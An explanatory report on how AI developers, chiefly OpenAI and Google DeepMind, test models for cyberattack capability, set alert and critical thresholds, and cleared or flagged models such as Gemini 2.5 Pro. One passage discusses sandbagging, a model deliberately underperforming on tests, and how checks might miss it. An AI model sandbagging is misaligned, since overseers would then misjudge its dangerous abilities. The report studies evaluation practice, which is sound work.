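# Alert thresholds and precautionary classification of AI cyber capability

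## How developers judge cyber risk, and why early models were cleared

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as hacking. A model that writes and debugs software can also, to some degree, find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which is as useful to a network's defenders as to its attackers. The developer therefore has to judge whether a model is good enough at this work to need special protection. Until early 2025, OpenAI and Google repeatedly concluded that their models were below the level at which they could do severe damage.

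Developers set the rules for this judgement in safety frameworks, documents that state which capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model reaches them. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February 2025, covers similar topics and applies to the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

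Companies write these rules for themselves and leave room to depart from them. Google warns that its adherence may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

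### From threat model to verdict

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI model to cause which harm, and how. OpenAI counts only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.

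The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each area of risk, High and Critical. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and defines each as the minimum a model must be able to do before a given route to severe harm becomes possible. The two 2025 documents word the four cyber thresholds as follows.

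| Threshold | Ability that defines it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Security controls on the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
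| OpenAI: Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or it devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google: Cyber Autonomy 1 | The model can "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security, for instance by automating them fully | Protection of the model's weights against theft; a reviewed argument for the adequacy of the safeguards before general release |
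| Google: Cyber Uplift 1 | The model can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and so cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more | The same as for Autonomy 1 |

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could do without it, so every claim about uplift needs a baseline. Google's baseline is the AI technology and tooling of 2024. People with little expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations, and Google's concern in its Autonomy 1 threshold is that automation would let them do so cheaply and at scale. Its Uplift 1 threshold concerns fairly well-resourced groups that target governments, critical businesses and infrastructure.

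None of these definitions contains a test score, so someone has to decide what "reasonably hardened" means in practice. A critical commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, since a model might multiply what human hackers can do long before it automates their work. OpenAI's text does seem to emphasize automation, because both its examples involve it, although the wording allows for other ways of removing bottlenecks. Google's Uplift 1 expressly covers assistance to humans.

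OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. For each evaluation, it sets in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or an outside evaluation. It considers all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome. If no score reaches its mark, however, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action.

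After a model is rated High, a second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The advisory group recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google's procedure adds an alert threshold, a warning mark set below the CCL.

### What the tests measure

Most published cyber scores come from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises in which the player has to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. One challenge might require attacking a web application over the network, another taking apart a program to find its weak point, and another breaking a badly built cipher. According to Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, CTFs are appealing because designers can build them for almost any skill at almost any difficulty, and a computer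 can grade them by checking whether the player has the flag.

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are convenient but not very realistic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), they follow attack paths scripted in advance and test technical skills in isolation. In a real campaign, attackers must also coordinate many steps, deceive people, hide their activity, and adjust to whatever the defenders do. A cyber range is more realistic. It is an emulated computer network in which a model must chain several attack steps together, for example by breaking into one machine and using what it learns there to reach the next. But OpenAI acknowledges that its own range has no defenders who might notice the intruder and stop the operation. The range also lacks much of the clutter of a network that people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to spot.

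Another kind of test is CVE-Bench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications inside a sealed environment. Quizzes measure a model's knowledge of cybersecurity. In an uplift study, people attempt tasks with a model's help, and researchers measure how much better they do. Goemans and colleagues regard uplift studies as informative but expensive and hard to do well, partly because volunteers rarely have the motives and constraints of criminals. They would not rely on these studies alone in any case, because an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent, a program that lets the model issue commands and act on the results. The agent might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

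A model's output varies from run to run, so testers usually let it try each challenge several times. The resulting score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the challenges in the set.

A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a challenge has a pass@1 of 10%. If the attempts are independent, its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

The same model can look weak or strong depending on k, the number of attempts it gets at each challenge. A high k shows what the model can do at its best, which matters when an attacker can retry freely. When a failed attempt might trigger an alarm, consistency matters more and pass@1 is the better measure. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex with pass@12 on the CTFs and pass@1 on CVE-Bench. More attempts do not help with a challenge that the model has no chance of solving.

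### The inability argument

A test score on its own does not show that a model is safe to release. The reasoning that connects the two is known as the inability argument in the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The practice of writing safety cases is borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) summarizes the inability argument as the claim that the risk is acceptable because the system lacks the ability to do serious harm, even if it tries. The fuller version that follows combines the longer treatments by Goemans and colleagues and in *Safety Cases* (2024).

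1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could enable serious attacks, or at least the easiest of them.
2. A model that could enable those attacks would also succeed at certain test tasks.
3. This model fails the tasks, or scores below the level that would matter.
4. The testers drew out the model's full ability, so its failure reflects what it cannot do.
5. The model will not acquire the ability while it is in use.

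Conclusion: the model does not enable serious attacks, even with every safeguard removed.

Goemans and colleagues work through an example in which a person with technical training but no security background wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer wants to know whether the model could raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so it tests the model on one set of CTFs about finding vulnerabilities and another about exploiting them. To interpret the model's scores, the developer also needs to know how real apprentices and non-experts score on the same sets.

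The first premise depends heavily on the word "easiest". Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that cannot enable even the least sophisticated harmful attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That seems sound as long as the attacks that are easiest for people are also easiest for models. The premise also covers only known types of attack. For new types, they propose monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, and they admit that harm could occur before the monitoring detects it.

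The argument works in only one direction, which explains much of what happened later. Failing a necessary task is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but passing does not establish that it has one, because a real attack demands more than the task does. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says a model must excel on all three of its cyber benchmarks to count as High, and even then may not be High. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a suite of 50 CTFs from the testing company Irregular. It calls strong performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world offensive uplift because the suite leaves out hardened real-world targets and the discovery of new vulnerabilities at scale.

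So only a low score can support a clear verdict. *Safety Cases* adds that the score should be low by a wide margin. Developers can estimate the margin by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how hard a version it can complete. A model that can complete only the easiest versions will probably stay harmless even if someone later finds a better way to use it.

### Verdicts from 2023 to early 2025

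The scores that follow are out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its newest model, and it had already assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The old disclosures still show how the inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, worked when models failed most of the tasks testers gave them.

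*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes the results qualitatively. Testers gave the models a command line and a range of CTFs. The stronger models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with longer exploration and planning. Google described its dangerous-capability tests as an early warning system that would show where to invest in safety next. It had not yet defined any CCLs when it first published the report, so it had no formal threshold to compare the results against.

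OpenAI did have a line by the time it released GPT-4o, the model behind much of ChatGPT's use in 2024. Its original framework rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and under the rule printed with OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) the company could deploy only models that rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. (The 2025 revision dropped the two lower ratings, which had played no part in operations.)

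OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a cyber evaluation of 172 capture-the-flag tasks from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. GPT-4o worked in a version of Linux with hacking tools and had ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It completed 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often began sensibly and could correct mistakes in its code, but then failed to change strategy when its first idea did not work, or missed the key insight needed to solve the task. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk Low because it did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough for a Medium rating.

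This is about as strong as the argument for clearing a model gets. Even with ten tries at each task, the model failed four-fifths of the exercises meant for schoolchildren. METR, an outside research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, also tested an agent built on GPT-4o and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Its 86 longer tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and other fields, so the result is only partly evidence about cyber.

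OpenAI opens its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) with a comparison instead, reporting that extensive testing found no significant increase in safety risk of any kind over existing models. This reasoning depends on the earlier verdicts. If those were right, a model that is no riskier needs no separate proof.

The most detailed of the early cases came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They used these and other incident records to identify seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, and looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. They then chose 50 challenges that test those stages from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security-testing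 company. Because the challenges were not public, the model was very unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data.

The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one shell command. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: 2 of 2 trivial, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. The trivial challenges only check that a model can follow instructions. The authors judged that the model could not enable "breakthrough capabilities for threat actors".

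The success rate varied widely by skill. It was 40% on operational security, which here means avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware development, about 11% on reconnaissance, and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that most CTF collections emphasise. The authors suggest that the evasion tasks may have been easier because they depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. This variation casts some doubt on the premise that a developer need only check the easiest attacks, because the attacks that are easy for a model may differ from those that are easy for a novice criminal.

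The verdict is also in some tension with Google's own Autonomy 1 threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale to what attackers already did, and they treated this as the milder finding. But Autonomy 1 is about cost, and a model could cross it without giving attackers any new technique. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, so it was presumably far from that level too. The paper's central argument is that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attacks, so a verdict about breakthroughs seems incomplete.

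In April 2025 OpenAI issued the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its first under the revised framework. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High in cybersecurity or the other two risk areas. OpenAI wrote in the framework that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that it expected to have to rely on safeguards soon.

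### Where the argument breaks down

The third premise depends on tests that models still fail. Once models improve enough to solve nearly all of a test, the test is saturated and no longer shows what they cannot do. Saturation does not show that a model is dangerous, because solving the test's tasks was never sufficient for a real attack, but the developer loses the evidence that used to support the clearance.

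*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later family of models, shows how narrow the useful range of difficulty can be. InterCode-CTF, the easy set in Google's older suite of challenges, had become too easy to measure improvement. The set drawn from Hack the Box, a training site for security professionals, was still too hard to reveal much. Two models of quite different ability could have scored similarly on both sets.

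Developers respond by making the tests harder. OpenAI, which had reported GPT-4o's results at three levels of competition, now reports only the professional one. In April 2025 it introduced its cyber range with the o3 card, and it has enlarged the range several times since. That July it rebuilt its CTF collection and removed tasks that had become trivial or tested nothing meaningful. Harder tests give models some room to fail again, but their scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. Each new test also needs a new pass mark and evidence that the mark corresponds to real danger. Goemans and colleagues also point out that a developer under commercial pressure has reason to prefer tasks that its model does badly on.

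Harder tests cannot sustain the argument indefinitely. *Safety Cases* rates it as strong for weak models but poor at scaling to more capable ones, because an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in question. The third premise would be false for such a system, and better tests would only confirm that.

Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and the fourth premise fails if the testers did not manage it. The same model can score very differently depending on its instructions, its tools and its scaffolding, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. Better engineering might have fixed some of the failures described above. GPT-4o sometimes printed files so large that they filled its working memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a budget of 30 single commands, got command syntax wrong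 and went round in loops, though the testers did try two different scaffolds to check that their result held. Nobody can now say how much higher either model would have scored with more effort. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep refining prompts, tools and extra training until the gains tail off, at least where the worry is a sophisticated attacker.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolding available. The company still treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because techniques keep improving after release. An outsider may also have resources that the testers lack. For example, Goemans and colleagues mention that a state with a private collection of undisclosed vulnerabilities could train the model on better examples than its developer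 has.

A more speculative worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could do this. The standard check is to train the model on worked solutions to the test tasks and see whether its score jumps. *Safety Cases* notes that this check could miss an ability if the examples are too few or too alike, or if the model can solve the task only by a method they do not demonstrate.

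The usual protection against all of these errors is to set the threshold low enough that a model scoring below it would not be dangerous even if it were somewhat more capable than its score suggests. This causes few problems while models score 1% on professional challenges. As scores rise, more and more models cross the threshold without anyone being able to show that they have the ability it is supposed to guard against.

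## Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches a cyber alert threshold

In the spring of 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, had passed an alert threshold for cyber risk. Google also found that the model had not reached either of the cyber Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so the stronger safeguards tied to a CCL did not yet apply. Both findings can be true because passing the alert threshold is mainly a forecast about the next models.

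### How an alert threshold works

Google tests its models in rounds, and a model can improve a good deal between rounds. If Google started on safeguards only after a test showed that a model had reached a CCL, the dangerous model would already exist and might already have users. Google therefore sets an alert threshold at a lower score, at which a model might reach the CCL before the next round. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

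The idea goes back to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024. The company aimed to test its models every time effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training. Effective compute combines a model's size, its training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into one figure. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company wanted warning tests that a model would pass before it came within one testing interval of the CCL.

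Suppose, with invented numbers, that the CCL corresponds to solving 10 of 12 hard challenges, and that models gain at most 4 challenges between rounds of testing. The alert should then be set at 6, because a model that solves 6 could solve 10 by the next round, so the company would have to start preparing. A model that solves 5 could reach only 9, so the company can wait. If the alert were set at 7, a model that solved 6 would not trigger it and could reach the CCL before anyone tested it again. An alert at 3 would also be safe, but the company would then prepare for models that could solve at most 7 by the next round.

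A company might respond to an alert by testing more often, so that models can improve less between tests. If it halves the interval, and models learn to solve at most 2 more challenges in that time, a model that solved 6 can solve at most 8 by the next test.

Developers can also use a score below the alert threshold to argue that a future model is unlikely to reach a CCL. Google says in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had already given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach one. The inability argument covers only the model that failed the tests, so extending it to a later model requires an assumption about how fast models improve.

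Google first stated that premise strongly. According to the card, if a model stays below the alert, "we can assume" that models developed before the next round will not reach the CCL. *Gemini 2.5*, the later technical report, says only that such models are "unlikely" to reach it. The softer wording seems right, since nobody knows in advance how large a gain is possible.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the version in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, omits the numbers from 2024. The company says only that it intends to regularly test its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

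### The assumption of continuous progress

Google cites section 3.5 of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) for the premise about pace. This Google DeepMind paper covers the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It calls the premise approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as developers put in more computing power, research effort and data.

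The authors do not claim that progress is smooth over time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, capabilities could grow very fast while still keeping pace with the research effort behind them. Tests scheduled by the calendar could then miss large gains between one test and the next. Version 1.0 of the framework measured the interval partly in effective compute, so faster growth would have automatically brought the tests closer together. A promise to test "regularly" does not have that effect, although the extra tests after exceptional increases partly make up for it.

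The authors argue from history that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard on improvement. The work splits into many smaller problems, and after a breakthrough on one of them, overall progress is usually still limited by the others. The authors cite a search through the history of technology that found several leaps, each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But the researchers had to look hard for them, and concluded that such a leap in AI was relatively unlikely.

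AI performance has been easier to predict on broad benchmarks than on individual tasks. In one study cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computing power predicted scores on broad benchmarks with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Most of the sudden improvements reported on single tasks are no larger than 50 percentage points, and the paper lists only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90%. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, where the improvement took more than a tenfold increase in training compute, which is unusual between one model and its successor.

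A cyber test is closer to the narrow kind. On a set of 12 challenges, a gain of 50 percentage points means solving 6 more. In the example above, that would take a model from 5 to 11, past both the alert threshold and the CCL in one step. The comparison is rough because the jumps in the literature often came with large increases in scale. Still, an improvement that isn't dramatic by the paper's standard could exceed a buffer of 4.

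The authors accept that some sudden gains in capability will happen. They consider these tolerable if they are rare, stay within a narrow ability, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. A model that suddenly excels at one skill will probably still get stuck on the others a real task requires. This is somewhat reassuring for cyberattacks, which require many skills, but less so when a human attacker can supply the missing ones.

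Suppose capability jumps inside the company between two rounds of testing. The company will still detect the jump if it tests the new model before release. But it will have a model at the CCL and no safeguards ready, so it must either hold the model back or release it without adequate protection, a choice the buffer was supposed to prevent.

A jump in capability can also happen after release, when someone outside the company finds a better way to instruct a model or equip it with tools. The authors call this potentially destabilizing, because users would suddenly have abilities that no one had tested for safety. The next scheduled test would come only after users already had them.

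A wider buffer protects against larger jumps but sets off the alert at a lower score. If models could solve 10 more challenges from one round to the next, the alert threshold in the example would fall to 0 and every model would reach it. The authors concede that adequate protection would be unaffordable if progress were completely unpredictable.

### What the tests showed

Google ran two sets of CTFs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older suite combines InterCode-CTF with a medium set that Google wrote and harder challenges from Hack the Box. The newer benchmark uses the private challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues selected and first tried on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google equates easy challenges with a college student's skill level, medium ones with a graduate student's, and hard ones with an experienced security professional's. It ran both sets on the March 2025 version of the model, but only the newer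 one on an updated version from May.

| Difficulty | Older suite: Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | New benchmark: Gemini 2.0 Flash | New benchmark: Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | New benchmark: Gemini 2.5 Pro, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 of 76 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Medium | 10 of 13 | 4 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 13 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The older suite could provide evidence only about Cyber Autonomy 1, the threshold for automating cheap end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations. A model that fails separate exercises is very unlikely to carry out a whole attack by itself, so Google accepts poor scores as evidence against full automation. Poor scores do not rule out Cyber Uplift 1, the threshold for cutting the cost of high-impact attacks tenfold, because the suite leaves out some stages of an attack and a model might speed up human attackers at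 those stages.

In another hypothetical case, an attack takes a team 100 working days, and the older suite tests skills that account for 40 of them. A model that failed every challenge in the suite could not run the attack alone, but it might still save the team most of the other 60 days.

Partial automation therefore counts towards Uplift 1, which is why Google uses the new benchmark as a stand-in for uplift. But partial automation can still fall far short of the threshold. Saving all 60 days would leave 40 of the original 100 days of work, a 2.5-fold reduction. A tenfold reduction would leave only 10 days, so the model would have to take over nearly all the work.

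Rodriguez and colleagues compare the framework behind the new benchmark to the measurement of inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, and the researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves. To find the costliest stages of an attack, they used records of real breaches from the security company Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks.

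Tests of the expensive stages would then measure how much a model lowers the cost. The paper suggests comparing the time a model needs with the time a person needs, and assessing how much expertise the model's user still needs and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. It proposes combining such measures into a "cost differential score" for each model.

Google published no such score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the number of challenges it solved. Google therefore had to use judgement to get from 4 of 12 hard challenges solved to a verdict about a tenfold saving. Google says it built the benchmark around four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security. It did not break the scores down by skill, so readers cannot tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, like Gemini 2.0 Flash, was much better at evading detection than at exploiting vulnerabilities.

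Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly three times as many medium challenges as Gemini 2.0 Flash and four times as many hard ones. Some of that gap is due to size, since Flash is Google's line of smaller and faster models. In the card, Google compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Pro instead, and describes the increase on the medium and hard challenges as significant.

The table covers too few challenges to support firm conclusions. If the 12 hard challenges were a random sample of all such tasks, a score of 4 would be consistent with a true success rate between about 14% and 61% (a 95% confidence interval). The May version solved one fewer easy challenge and two more medium ones than the March version, but these differences could easily be chance, and Google judged the two versions roughly equal. The card does not give the number of attempts per challenge.

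### The alert passed and the CCL not reached

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached either cyber CCL but had passed the alert threshold for Uplift 1. It thought revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model that reached the CCL.

It describes the hard challenges as representative of real-world scenarios, and it ruled out Uplift 1 because the model still failed most of them. These challenges are a reasonable match for the threshold, because Uplift 1 concerns attacks on well-defended organisations and critical infrastructure, which professionals carry out. A model that solves a third of professional-level challenges could help a professional with parts of the work, but given these scores it seems unlikely to cut the whole cost by a factor of ten.

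The verdict on Autonomy 1 may have been correct, but it is less convincing. Google again relied on the model's trouble with the hardest, professional-level challenges, which is weak evidence here because Autonomy 1 concerns attacks on organisations with limited security. A model that solves 75 of 76 college-level challenges and 10 of 13 graduate-level ones may well have the separate skills that such an attack needs. It would still have to chain them together without help, and individual CTF challenges measure that poorly.

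Google did not report an alert for Autonomy 1, even though the model had nearly saturated the older suite below the hard level. The company did not explain why, but it may tie its alert for that threshold to the hard challenges, of which the model solved 1 in 13 in the older suite.

Google also did not publish the score that triggers the Uplift 1 alert or the score that would correspond to the CCL. It says that it sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. The actual threshold must differ from the 6 hard challenges in the worked example, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it after solving only 4. It might be lower, or it might also count medium challenges.

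Outsiders therefore cannot check how far the model had passed the alert threshold, or whether the remaining buffer was wide enough for the pace of progress. The framework also allows Google DeepMind to adjust an alert threshold, for the stated reason that progress might make the buffer too small. Lowering the threshold would address that problem, but outsiders could not tell if the company raised it instead.

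When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind first assesses how close it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with outside experts if necessary. It then draws up a response plan for approval by internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. The plan might require only more tests if the model is still far from the CCL, or it might put release or further development on hold if the model poses a risk for which no adequate safeguards are available.

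Under Google DeepMind's 2024 version of the rule, if a model passed the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, the company "would" either put further deployment or development on hold or take extra steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected. Under the 2025 version, a plan "may" include a hold, which gave Google more freedom to continue than it had a year earlier.

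For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google announced a plan that included more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. The framework divides mitigations into those that protect the model's weights from theft and those that counter misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering or detecting abuse. Google did not say which of these it was speeding up, how often it would test, or when the mitigations had to be ready. It kept the model available and released the updated version in May.

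That update was the first test of the plan. For every other CCL, Google relied on the March results and did not test the May version, because the March version had stayed below those alert thresholds. The Uplift 1 alert meant that Google could no longer presume the next version was safe, so it repeated a subset of the cyber evaluations and concluded that the May version had not reached that CCL either.

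The alert did not oblige Google to apply any particular safeguard. Google DeepMind (2025) kept the early-warning tests when it revised the framework in September 2025, and in April 2026 it addressed the gap between an alert and a CCL by adding Tracked Capability Levels. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a CCL.

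The next generation of models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to an extract from Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced on the website ConductAtlas. This does not make the 2025 alert a mistake, since Google had said only that a model might reach the CCL within months.

### The late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company appeared to have broken several public promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them. It had made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at an AI safety summit in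 Seoul in May 2024.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told the magazine on 2 April that the company tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson named internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations, which Google uses to guide its release decisions, but did not say whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had examined the model. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety afterwards.

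The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, lists evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the tests Google ran before release. It gives no results from them, so readers could not learn that the model had reached a cyber alert threshold. Google promises separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported the next day that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had called the document "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still not have, or that it might have a new policy of withholding the results until a model was available to all users. Google called any suggestion that it had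 reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller technical report would follow once it made the final version of the model generally available.

Another critic, Wildeford, said that such a thin and late report made it impossible to verify Google's safety commitments, according to the technology site Dataconomy. Thomas Woodside noted that Google had last reported on dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Woodside's criticism is not quite fair for cyber, because Rodriguez and colleagues had published the scores of an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash in March 2025. But that was a research paper about a less capable model, and it could not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold.

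Google disclosed the alert between 16 April and 9 May, about three to six and a half weeks after the model's release. The 9 May edition of the model card includes the alert, the scores and the response plan. An earlier edition probably did too, because Google marks the results for the May version as updates and mentions correcting an earlier figure in the same part of the card.

The later edition rules out one of Bankston's explanations, because Google published the results while the model was still a preview. The other could still be true, since Google has not given the date it finished the cyber tests. Its own rules would have allowed it to release the model before finishing them, because the results for Gemini 2.0 had cleared the next generation in advance.

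The delay probably did little direct harm. An alert does not require Google to restrict the model that triggered it, so an earlier card would not by itself have changed what users could do with the model. But if a dangerous model might be only a few months away, the organisations that would have to defend against it lost weeks they could have used to prepare.

Google's framework did not require the company to warn governments or other outside bodies. In the 2024 version, Google DeepMind said it was exploring policies for alerting relevant bodies when a model reached a warning threshold in its tests. In the 2025 version, the company commits only to aim to inform governments, and only when a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

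## Gemini 3 and later models after the first alert

After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in spring 2025, Google's strongest models continued to reach it. Google still found them below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a verdict it gave at least six more models between August 2025 and August 2026. In the same period, Gemini models went from failing most of Google's hard challenges to solving nearly all of them. Google also introduced a harder set of challenges and rewrote the definition of the CCL, so the same verdict rests on different evidence for different models.

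| Model | Date | Published scores on the hardest tests | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | None | Not stated | Not reached |
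| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | None | Not stated | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | Reached | Not reached |

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind says in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) that it ran its full set of safety tests because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

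On the older suite of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. On the newer benchmark, the private set that Google uses as a stand-in for uplift, it solved 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved 4 of the 12 hard ones in the spring. But Google had since made a few challenges in this benchmark more realistic and therefore harder, so Deep Think may have improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro despite the equal scores.

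As in the spring, Google reasoned that the model had reached neither cyber CCL because it still struggled with the hardest challenges, which Google DeepMind describes as the most representative of real-world difficulty. This argument was again weak for Cyber Autonomy 1, the threshold for cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations, and it was weaker than before because a model had now solved every medium challenge in the older suite. Google said it had deployed cyber mitigations and was still testing more often, but it described in detail only its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

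### A new definition of the cyber CCL

On 22 September 2025, Google published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which has only one cyber CCL because Google dropped Autonomy 1 and redefined Uplift 1. A model reached Uplift 1 under version 2.0 if it cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 instead requires the model to provide enough uplift with such attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale".

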